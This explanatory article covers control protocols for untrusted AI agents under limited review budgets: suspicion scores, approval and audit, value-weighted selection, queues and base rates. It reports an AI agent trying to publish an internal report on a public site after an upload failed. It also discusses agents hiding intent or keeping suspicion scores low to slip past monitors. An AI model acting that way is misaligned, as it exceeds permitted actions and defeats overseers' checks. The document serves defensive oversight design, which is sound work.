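# Control protocols for untrusted AI agents under a limited approval or audit budget

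## What is a limited review budget for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can edit files, run commands and send messages as well as write text. Suppose a company's software agent makes 1,000 requests to act each day, and staff have time to review only 20 of them properly. The company's *review budget*, the number of reviews it can make in a given period, is then 20 a day. The company needs a rule for choosing which requests to review and what to do with the other 980. This rule matters most when the agent is untrusted, because a single harmful request may be among the 1,000.

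The example is hypothetical, but its scale is plausible. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask a person to approve actions while the agent works, and that a single coding task can trigger dozens of these requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts developers for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a month on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to a GitHub figure cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

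Researchers in the field of AI control test rules of this kind on models they have made to misbehave. This account is based on inspection theory, statistics and deployed approval systems. Inspection theory is the branch of game theory about an inspector who can make only a few inspections and another party who might gain by breaking the rules. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace it to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and describe its later use in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

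### What "untrusted" means

The agent in the example is an *untrusted agent*, which means it is capable enough to be useful, but the company has no assurance that its intentions are good. This is a planning assumption that a company can make without any evidence that the model is hostile.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted. It may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March 2026 that it was not seeing in practice. The defence in all four cases is to block the action, so whoever reviews a request does not need to work out the cause before deciding.

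The assumption does make the design harder, though, because a deceptive agent may disguise a bad request, which a careless agent has no reason to do. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the model that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and warn against treating this reviewer as protection from a model that strategically hides its intent. Planning for deception also means using some of the 20 reviews on requests that a trustworthy agent would have got right anyway.

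### The path of one proposal

Suppose the agent asks to upload an error log to an outside debugging site. The upload is a *proposal*, an action the agent has asked to take but has not yet taken. The *control protocol* is the fixed rule that determines what happens to each proposal.

The protocol first gives each proposal a *suspicion score*, a number that ranks proposals by how likely they are to be harmful. A simple program or a small model can score all 1,000 without using any of the 20 reviews. The log upload might score 91 out of 100 and a spelling correction 3. Proposals that score above a set *threshold* go to review. With a threshold of 85, the upload joins the queue and the spelling correction runs at once. A reviewer then reads the upload request, perhaps opens the log, and decides. If the reviewer approves, the upload runs. If not, the protocol may call for a *replacement*, which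 is another action, or another actor's work, used instead of the refused one. The agent might store the log on an internal drive.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar process in Codex. The agent requests approval when it wants to cross the boundary of its sandbox, the area where it may work without asking. A separate reviewing agent returns a decision with a reason. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer course or stop and ask the user. The software reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not show that the action was unsafe. With 20 reviews a day, some proposals will go unreviewed, so a protocol needs a rule for handling them. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Authorization you build*, state that an absent operator must never count as permission.

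In the same slides, each approval covers one exact action. If the reviewer approves the upload of a particular log and the log then changes, the approval lapses. The system checks for such changes just before it acts. This is sound practice, but a proposal that keeps changing can use up several of the 20 reviews.

In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. At the same ratio, the company in the example would have 72 proposals a day at the sandbox boundary and enough people to review 20 of them. The sandbox would greatly reduce the number of proposals needing review, but the company would still have to choose which ones its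 people review.

How well the protocol chooses depends partly on the *proposal distribution*, meaning how often each kind of proposal occurs, harmless and harmful. Suppose that 10 of the day's 1,000 proposals are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all proposals that are harmful, is then 1%. Suppose also that 6 of the 10 land among the 20 that go to review, and that the reviewer recognises 3 of those 6. Then:

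- the *selection rate*, the share of harmful proposals sent to review, is 6/10, or 60%;
- the *reviewer accuracy*, the share of reviewed harmful proposals that the reviewer recognises, is 3/6, or 50%;
- the *catch rate*, the share of harmful proposals caught, is the product of the two: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%.

Seven harmful proposals get through. Four never reach a reviewer, and a reviewer lets the other three pass. A better scoring program would help only with the four that aren't reviewed.

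In real use, nobody knows these rates, because nobody knows which unreviewed proposals were harmful. An operator can estimate them with a *control evaluation*, which tests the whole setup on the assumption that the agent may be hostile. One complete execution of the test is a *run*, and the number that fixes the run's controllable random choices is its *seed*.

### Approval and audit

The log upload went through an *approval*, a review before the action runs, which can prevent it. The company could instead have used an *audit*, a review after the action has run, which can only detect, undo or deter it. Inspectors traditionally have similar aims, which *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes as deterring violations and, where deterrence fails, detecting them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

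For some actions an audit is enough. Suppose the agent makes a bad edit to a file under version control, a system that keeps the earlier versions of every file. An auditor who finds the edit six hours later can put the old version back. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back.
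3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An edit that stays inside the company normally meets all three. Even so, the audit should not wait too long. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague changes the same file after the agent does. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions preserved it when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits.

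Now suppose the error log contains customer records and the agent uploads it without approval. An auditor notices five minutes later and deletes the copy from the outside site. Anyone who downloaded it in those five minutes still has it, and the site's operator may have a backup. The third condition failed when the data arrived. A faster audit would not have prevented this, because an audit starts after the action has run. An audit still lets the company withdraw the agent's access, warn its customers and stop a second upload. The prospect of an audit might also have discouraged the agent beforehand, if it took audits into account, but once it tried to upload the log, only an approval check could have kept the data inside the company.

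Anthropic describes a case of this kind from its own offices. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the action before it ran and asked the user what to do, whereas an audit would have found the report after it was already public.

An action is reversible only if its consequences can be undone, which may not be clear from the command. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a release, and that cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. It argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review are justified beforehand. An edit to a file that the company's systems publish automatically is therefore in the same category as the upload.

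Deployed systems already make roughly this distinction. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, skips that check for edits inside the project folder because developers can review them through version control. It classes sending internal data outside as irreversible loss. A framework for AI agents from IMDA, a Singapore government body, recommends human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of the human oversight itself. Individual users make similar choices. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and that an engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each step by hand when working on live infrastructure.

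It is less clear how much of an agent's work is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers read-only tools, and 115, more than half of the rest, in the highest, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched. The counts also give little indication of how often agents use each tool. Still, they suggest that a company should expect agents to propose irreversible actions routinely.

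### What the budget consists of

Reviewers' time is the most obvious part of a review budget. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, 20 reviews take five hours. Reviewing all 1,000 proposals would take 250 hours, a full day's work for about 31 people.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows a review budget running short as proposals outgrow the time available to review them. The study followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, although no one had decided which changes should go unread. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated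 review made up for much of the decline, and developers did not later reverse changes at a higher rate, so the study gives no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, propose that the organisation set in advance a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. When proposals exceed it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The limit has to be a number of cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a percentage does not define a policy unless it comes with the expected number of cases for human review. In the example, 2% of 1,000 proposals is 20 reviews, but if the agent's output triples, 2% is 60 reviews, and the staff still have five hours.

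Spreading the same five hours over more cases may make each review less reliable. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that a system that sends a person 500 requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because every routine request draws on the same attention. Turan's evidence is a simulation that assumes reviewers tire, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

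When a model does the scoring or reviewing, computing cost matters. Anthropic reduces it by using two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no on each action it receives, and a slower stage reasons at length about only the actions the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions, the filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and 0.4% were still blocked after the second stage. At those rates, 1,000 harmless actions would lead to about 85 slower checks and 4 mistaken refusals. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on several plans for this extra computation, so it bears that cost for them.

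Approvals also cause delay, because the action, and often the agent, must wait until the reviewer decides. Vorwerck describes an agent at the self-driving company Nuro that worked from ten at night until five in the morning. If it had needed a person's approval at midnight, it would probably have stood idle until someone woke up. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often with a model as reviewer than under manual approval, though they acknowledge that even automated review is somewhat slower than no review.

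An audit does not delay the agent, but any harm remains until the auditor reviews the action. A company might therefore reserve 15 of its 20 daily reviews for approving proposals to send something outside the company, and use the other 5 to audit file edits. If the agent makes 40 outgoing proposals in one day, 25 will be left unreviewed, and the protocol needs a rule for whether they wait until the next day, use reviews reserved for audits, or do not run at all.

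## Which proposals should be reviewed?

The simplest way to choose 20 of a day's 1,000 proposals for review is to pick them at random. Each proposal then has a 2% chance of review whether or not it is harmful, so the selection rate is 2%. If 10 proposals a day are harmful, a reviewer will see one about every five days.

A company that knows anything about its proposals can do better by ranking them. It might review the proposals with the highest suspicion scores, or those where a review would prevent the most harm on average. These rankings often differ, because reviewing a proposal that is probably harmless can still prevent the most harm on average.

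### Reviewing the highest scores

To review by score, the company sets a threshold so that the number of proposals scoring above it matches the budget. If the budget covers 2% of proposals, the threshold is the score that 98% of them fall below, called the 0.98 quantile. In general, if the budget covers a share b of proposals, the threshold is the 1 − b quantile of the scores. The company can find it without knowing which proposals were harmful, by sorting a typical day's 1,000 scores from highest to lowest and putting the threshold just below the twentieth.

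How many harmful proposals this rule selects depends on how well the scores separate them from the harmless ones. Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that harmful scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Suppose also that harmful proposals are too rare to affect the threshold. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, the calculation for a 2% budget has two steps:

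1. The threshold t must leave 2% of harmless scores above it, so 1 − Φ(t) = 0.02, which gives t ≈ 2.05.
2. Harmful scores have mean 2, so the share of them above the threshold is 1 − Φ(2.05 − 2) = 1 − Φ(0.05) ≈ 0.48.

The selection rate is about 48%, or 24 times the rate for random review. The same calculation gives these results for other budgets:

| Review budget | Threshold | Selection rate by score | Selection rate at random |
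|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 1% |
| 2% | 2.05 | 48% | 2% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 88% | 20% |

The first reviews are worth the most. Reviewing 10% of proposals instead of 2% takes five times as much staff time and raises the selection rate by 28 percentage points.

With a base rate of 1%, harmful proposals take up some of the 20 review places, so the threshold has to rise to about 2.15. On an average day, reviewers then see 4.4 of the 10 harmful proposals and 15.6 harmless ones, so the selection rate is 44%. For 6 of the 10 harmful proposals to be reviewed, as in the earlier example, the mean harmful score would have to be about 2.45.

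If a higher score always means a higher probability of harm, no other way of choosing 20 proposals finds more harmful ones on average. But the two bell curves are assumptions, and they would change if the mix of proposals changed or the agent learned to keep its scores low.

### Weighing the size of the harm

Ranking by score treats a spoiled test file and a leaked customer database as equally bad. To tell them apart, the company needs three estimates for each proposal: the probability that it is harmful, the size of the harm if it is, and the reviewer accuracy for that kind of proposal. Their product is the harm that a review would avoid on average. The value rule is to review a proposal when

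probability of harm × size of harm × reviewer accuracy > price of a review.

Suppose one proposal has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm and another has a 10% chance of causing 10. Their expected harms are 10 and 1. If the reviewer recognises half of the harmful proposals of either kind, reviewing the first avoids 5 units of harm on average and reviewing the second avoids 0.5. If a review must avoid at least 2 units to be worthwhile, only the first proposal should be reviewed. Ranking by score would select the second instead, because in the normal example with a 1% base rate, the first scores 1.0 and the second scores 2.2, and the threshold is 2.15.

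The price in this rule is a shadow price, meaning the harm that the company could have avoided by using the review on another proposal. To set it, the company calculates the value of reviewing each proposal on a typical day and picks the price that 20 of these values exceed, so that the expected number of reviews equals the budget. The price is therefore also a quantile, but of review values instead of scores.

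A single cut-off is best. To see why, suppose a plan reviews a proposal where review would avoid 3 units of harm and skips one where it would avoid 5. Swapping them avoids 2 more units of harm with the same number of reviews. The company can keep swapping until every review it makes avoids at least as much harm as any review it skips would, at which point its plan is a single cut-off.

Researchers who study *learning to defer*, in which a model passes some of its cases to an expert, have proved more general versions. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, consider a model that may consult an expert on at most a share b of cases. The best rule consults the expert on the share b of cases with the largest expected reduction in loss, but skips any case where no reduction is expected, so part of the budget may go unused. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign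 Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a similar result for several experts who can each take a fixed share of the work. Their rule subtracts a fixed amount for each expert from that expert's expected performance on a case, then assigns the case to the expert with the highest result.

The same comparison can determine how thorough a review should be. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and the extra information that the expert will see. The information is worth acquiring exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for acquiring it. A reviewer deciding whether to open the error log before approving or rejecting an upload faces the same choice, and must weigh the expected reduction in loss against the minutes spent reading the log.

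If the shadow price stays well above the cost of one more review, the budget is too small, and hiring more reviewers would pay for itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a simple case in which every action carries the same expected harm. If errors do not spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If unreviewed errors cause further errors, the cheapest policy can be to review only some of the actions. In the paper's example, the harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

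**How much does weighing harm help?** *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that make 20 tool calls per task, 14% of which are irreversible. Every method had the same computing budget. Ranking calls by their probability of failure left 14.75% of tasks with at least one seriously harmful failure. Ranking them by probability times consequence reduced this to 5.82%.

This overstates the gain for a company that is short of human reviewers, because ranking by probability times consequence also sent almost twice as many calls to a person (12.6% against 6.9%). A version that penalized the use of human attention as well as computing sent 8.7% of calls to a person and had harmful failures in 7.02% of tasks. With an automated check and no human approvals, weighing the consequence reduced the share of tasks with harmful failures from 19.25% to 15.53%. The simulation assumes that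 human approval prevents 96% of failures, and its failures are honest mistakes. The results support the ranking, but the size of the effect could be quite different in practice.

Since the 1970s, the US tax agency, the IRS, has used models to select the taxpayers most likely to have misreported. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared selection rules on about 71,900 returns from the agency's random audits, with a budget of 0.644% of returns. Predicting the amount of misreporting instead of its probability raised more revenue and moved audits towards people with high incomes, who misreport the largest sums. A more flexible model of the probability was more accurate than a simple one, but it moved audits towards people with low and middle incomes. A more accurate suspicion score can therefore direct reviews away from the largest losses.

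Black and colleagues also tried ranking IRS audits by their return on cost. This concentrated audits almost entirely on people with low incomes, whom the agency can audit cheaply by post. If some of an untrusted agent's proposals take longer to review than others, the value rule should likewise divide the harm avoided by the reviewer's time. But a long, tangled proposal could then drop down the list because it takes so long to check.

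Reviewer accuracy is probably the hardest of the three estimates to make, and it can reverse a ranking. If the reviewer recognises only 5% of the possible disasters in the example but 60% of the nuisances, a review avoids 0.5 units of harm for the disaster and 0.6 for the nuisance. Workplace safety inspections give some idea of how much this matters. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) measured the effect of inspections that the US safety agency OSHA had assigned at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most, and nearly as many as that by choosing those with the most expected injuries.

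If agent reviews work in the same way, a company could leave reviewer accuracy out of the ranking and lose little. That might not hold where reviewers miss almost all harm of some kinds. The estimate of harm should also be current. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains that OSHA tends to prioritise workplaces with high past injury rates, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones today.

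So far, the value rule has assumed that unreviewed proposals run. The company could also refuse some without a review, and this changes which proposals are worth reviewing. Suppose a proposal has a 90% chance of causing harm of 100, and refusing it would waste 5 units of useful work if it were harmless. The average loss is 90 from running it and 0.5 from refusing it. Even a perfect review would reduce the loss by only 0.5, so the company should refuse the proposal without one. If the chance of harm were 5%, the average loss would be 5 from running it and 4.75 from refusing it, and a perfect review would avoid a loss of 4.75.

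Social media companies use a rule like this for harmful posts, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Software removes posts above a high threshold, keeps those below a low one and sends the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng argue that the middle band is only a rough guide to which posts people should review. Two posts can have the same average harmfulness while the software is much less certain about one of them, and that one is more worth reviewing.

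### When proposals arrive one at a time

An auditor can wait until evening, sort the whole day's proposals and review the top 20. Waiting that long for approvals would stop the agent, so the company has to decide whether to review each proposal without having seen the later ones.

A fixed threshold of 2.15 sends an average of 20 proposals a day to review. The number will be between about 16 and 24 on roughly two days in three, and above 20 on a little under half of days. If reviewers stop at 20, later proposals either run without review or wait, however suspicious they are.

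One remedy is to recalculate the threshold during the day, based on how many reviews and proposals remain. Suppose that by midday 500 proposals have arrived and 14 have gone to review. The company has 6 reviews left for the next 500 proposals, enough for 1.2% of them, so the threshold rises to about 2.38. If only 4 had gone to review, 16 reviews would remain, enough for 3.2%, and the threshold would fall to about 1.93. A review used in the morning is no longer available in the afternoon, when the company might have found a better use for it.

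Wu and colleagues use an adjustable penalty on review that does much the same thing without a forecast. A counter rises each time an expert receives a case and falls otherwise, and the penalty is a fixed multiple of the counter. For a 2% budget, each review would add 0.98 and each unreviewed proposal would subtract 0.02, so it would take 49 unreviewed proposals to offset one review. A larger multiple keeps the review rate closer to the budget but makes the choices worse, because they then depend more on how many recent cases were reviewed than on the case itself.

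In one set of experiments, pairs of human or machine classifiers shared a stream of images, text or tables. Assigning cases by context produced fewer errors than assigning them at random, at every capacity tested. Holding cases and assigning them in groups of 100 reduced errors slightly more but added delay. A company could similarly collect approval requests for an hour and review the most valuable ones, if its agents had other work in the meantime.

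Earlier research on spending a fixed total budget is known as "bandits with knapsacks". *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (2015) gives the example of a system that chooses which adverts to show while staying within a limit on how often each can appear. Results depend on what the running total counts. Zhang and colleagues also tested a running total of the estimated risk of an agent's unchecked calls, and required a check once the total reached a limit. With the same amount of computing, seriously harmful failures rose from 7.02% to 11.82% of tasks. After the total reached the limit, the system used its checks on low-risk calls late in the task.

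A daily count also doesn't show how long requests wait in the queue. If a review takes 15 minutes on average, one reviewer can finish four an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from request to decision, in hours, is 1 ÷ (4 − requests per hour). This is one hour at 3 requests an hour, two and a half hours at 3.6, and five hours at 3.8. A threshold that fills all of the reviewer's time makes agents wait a long time, so the company should leave the reviewer some spare time.

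Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends a post to human review only if the weighted expected loss from leaving it unreviewed exceeds a delay penalty, which the algorithm estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. They measure each rule's excess loss against a benchmark with the same review capacity. If software makes every decision, or people review every post, the excess loss can grow in proportion to how long posts stay online. With their algorithm, it grows with the square root of that time, so when posts stay online 100 times as long, the excess loss grows about 10-fold instead of 100-fold. They also prove that no deterministic rule can improve on this square-root growth.

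*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best confidence threshold below which a language model should pass a question to busy experts. In its experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. The paper's formula then implies that the model should never pass on a question when its own answer has more than about a 69% chance of being right, even if no other questions are waiting. If the experts cleared each question immediately, the limit would be 75%. The threshold falls as the queue grows, so the same question may deserve review when the queue is short but not when it is long.

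When a company uses an untrusted agent, a long approval queue means that riskier proposals go unreviewed. A burst of routine requests can therefore weaken the protection if unreviewed proposals run by default, or lead to lost work if they are held or refused. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking the age of the approval queue and the number of approvals per hour, which would at least let the company see when this is happening.

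### Learning only from the cases reviewed

Each of these rules depends on risk estimates, which the company can correct mainly from the proposals it reviews. If the scoring program wrongly rates one kind of database command as safe, those commands run without review, so reviewers never report a problem and the program keeps rating them as safe.

Saketos and colleagues observed this failure in a learner that relied on its average results so far. After a few good results, it stopped sending one type of question to the experts, so it never received the answers that would have corrected it. Their own algorithm uses an estimate of the model's accuracy close to the lowest value that the reviewed cases allow. When few questions of a type have been reviewed, the estimate is very low, so the algorithm sends more of that type to the experts. The estimate rises as evidence comes in.

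Having to learn the accuracies adds loss compared with a rule given them from the start. At worst, this extra loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so 100 times as many cases lead to about 10 times the extra loss. When the accuracies are well away from the threshold, it grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of cases.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that learners relying on their current best estimates did about as well as learners that deliberately explored. They think this is because the capacity limits kept every classifier supplied with cases, and each case gave feedback on the classifier that handled it. Reviewing an agent's proposals is closer to the setting of Saketos and colleagues, since a harmful action that runs unreviewed may never be discovered.

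The company also cannot assume that a confident score is correct. On medical exam questions, Saketos and colleagues found that a small language model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its sampled answers agreed. A rule that treated agreement as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of their best learning rule. The same rule did reasonably well on two sets of mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide to correctness. The value rule is especially sensitive to errors in the probability because it multiplies the probability by the size of the harm, whereas a score threshold only needs the scores to rank proposals in the right order. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, using raw scores instead of corrected probabilities raised the share of tasks with harmful failures by 1.2 percentage points.

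Random review is a good way to measure how much harm occurs, though a poor way to find it. The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether the IRS could get the same estimate from audits chosen for revenue. Always auditing the returns with the highest predictions raised a lot of revenue but gave a badly biased estimate of total misreporting. Making a small share of the audits random removed much of the bias.

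Henderson and colleagues also designed a method that removes the bias entirely but makes the estimate noisier. It gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection and then weights each result by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 returns.

In the example with normal scores, suppose the company moves 2 of its 20 daily reviews from the top of the list to a random draw from the rest. The number of harmful proposals that reach a reviewer falls slightly, from about 4.4 a day to 4.2. But reviewers find a harmful proposal in the random draw only about once every 85 days, because about 6 in every 1,000 of the remaining proposals are harmful. The company would need months to learn much about what its scores miss. It could learn faster by drawing more heavily from proposals with middling scores and correcting for the uneven sampling with Henderson and colleagues'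 weights.

Lykouris and Weng's more targeted algorithm reserves a separate place in the queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions, and reviewers take that post first. It holds only one such post at a time, so that learning does not use up the capacity to review other posts. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, also look for the most informative cases, which they define as those on which the remaining candidate rules disagree most. Their method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert queries. It requires training cases with known answers, so a company could use it on past incidents to learn which reviewers are good at which kinds of proposal.

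Those strengths may change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, 2026) allows for changes in both the availability and the accuracy of experts, since people work shifts and get tired. Most of the guarantees above rest on stronger assumptions. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, and Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer sees exactly how harmful a post is. If the company's reviewer recognises only half of the harmful proposals, the other half are recorded as harmless, and a scoring program that learns from those records will give similar proposals lower scores in future.

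## How do results depend on what the agent proposes?

The 48% selection rate in the earlier example came from a particular scoring program, a budget of 20 reviews in 1,000 proposals, and an assumed mix of proposals. If a company kept the program and the budget but gave the agent a different kind of work, the selection rate could be very different, and the catch rate would change with it. A result such as "catches 24% of harmful proposals" is therefore of little use without a description of the proposals the protocol was tested on.

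The calculations below start from the same example, with mean scores of 0 for harmless proposals and 2 for harmful ones, and change one feature at a time. Unless stated otherwise, harmful proposals are too rare to affect the threshold.

### Harmless proposals that look suspicious

Suppose the agent starts doing database maintenance alongside its ordinary coding. Now 5% of its harmless proposals are unusual, with scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. On average they look more suspicious than the harmful ones. With a 2% budget, the threshold t has to satisfy

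0.95 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 0.05 × [1 − Φ(t − 3)] = 0.02.

The first term covers the ordinary harmless proposals and the second covers the unusual ones. The solution is t ≈ 3.28, and the share of harmful proposals above it is 1 − Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.10. The selection rate has fallen from 48% to about 10%, although the harmful proposals' scores have not changed. Nearly all of the 20 reviews now go to harmless maintenance work.

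| Unusual share of harmless proposals | Threshold for 20 reviews | Selection rate | Proposals a day above the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05 | 48% | 20 |
| 1% | 2.25 | 40% | 28 |
| 2% | 2.50 | 31% | 36 |
| 5% | 3.28 | 10% | 60 |
| 10% | 3.84 | 3% | 101 |

Random review would select 2%, so when a tenth of the harmless work is unusual, the scoring program is barely worth having.

If the company keeps the old threshold of 2.05 in the 5% case, about 60 proposals a day compete for 20 review slots. Reviewers would see 16% of the harmful proposals if they picked 20 at random, but only 10% if they picked the 20 with the highest scores, because the probability of harm in this mix peaks at a score of about 2.7 and then falls. Reviewing only proposals that score between about 2.4 and 3.1 would raise the share to 21%, but the proposals with the highest scores would then run without review.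 A scoring program that can tell maintenance from harm would be a better solution.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar effect in real software files. A malware detector flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with programming tools represented in its training data, but 29.9% of those built with an unfamiliar set of tools at the same threshold. It had partly learned to recognise the tools instead of the malware. A second detector, which used structural features of the files, still identified 99.2% of the malware. The number of harmless proposals that look suspicious therefore depends on the scoring program as well as on the work.

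In a simulated company network, Canale also tested a system that treats a program's first appearance as a warning sign but discounts signs that occur often. When staff installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the system found 5% of attacks by new malicious programs, down from 70%.

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, can hide this kind of failure because it averages over the whole ranking, while the budget reaches only the very top. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, adding the unusual 5% lowers the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.89, because 95% of the harmless proposals still score low. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) tested fraud scores in a simulator of Brazil's instant-payment system. Removing statistics about the receiving account raised the AUC from 0.94 to 0.99, but it cut the share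 of stolen money that the rule flagged or blocked before payment from 88% to 43%.

The selection rate also falls if the agent makes more ordinary harmless proposals and the number of reviews stays the same. If the agent makes 10,000 proposals a day and staff still review 20, the budget is 0.2%, the threshold is 2.88 and the selection rate is 19%. In Canale's simulation, multiplying people and traffic by ten reduced the share of attacks found within ten false alarms a day from 62% to 32%.

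### Rare harm and the base-rate fallacy

The base rate has a different effect. With 1 harmful proposal in 100, the selection rate was 44%, and with 1 in 10,000 it is 48%. The difference is in what the reviewers find. In the first case, they meet a harmful proposal about once in every 4.5 reviews. In the second, the share of reviews that meet one is

0.0001 × 0.48 ÷ 0.02 = 0.0024,

or about one in 420. At 20 reviews a day, that is one every three weeks.

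Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of overlooking this and judging how likely an alarm is to be right from the detector's accuracy alone. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Of a million people tested, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

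Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. If the detector flags every intrusive record and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it flags only 70% of the intrusive records, 58% of its alarms are still right. But if it flags every intrusive record and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 10,000, only 17% of its alarms are right. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a system.

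When harm is very rare, a company that reviews 2% of proposals will mostly review harmless ones, so the review budget sets the false-alarm rate almost directly. The company could raise the threshold until half of the proposals it reviewed were harmful. With 1 harmful proposal in 10,000, that threshold would be about 5.4, and only about 1 in 3,000 harmful proposals would score above it. A low hit rate therefore doesn't indicate that the rule is failing, though it may affect how carefully people review.

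A high hit rate can be just as misleading. If 5% of proposals are harmful, 50 harmful ones arrive each day, and even a perfect ranking could send only 20 of them to review. In the example, the threshold rises to 2.54 and nearly 15 of the 20 reviewed proposals are harmful, but the selection rate is only 29%. Zeimarani and colleagues raised the fraud rate in their simulator to five times its usual level without changing the team or the rules. The rules they tested then stopped only 9% to 16% of the stolen money before payment.

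The same arithmetic applies when hospitals screen for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of those stays and raised six false alerts for every true one.

### Obvious and subtle harm

The scores of harmful proposals also vary. The usual 2% budget selects 83% of these proposals if their mean score is 3 instead of 2, but 15% if it is 1. A company that tests its protocol on blatant sabotage and then uses it against subtle sabotage could see a similar drop even if the scoring program, the budget and the harmless work stay the same.

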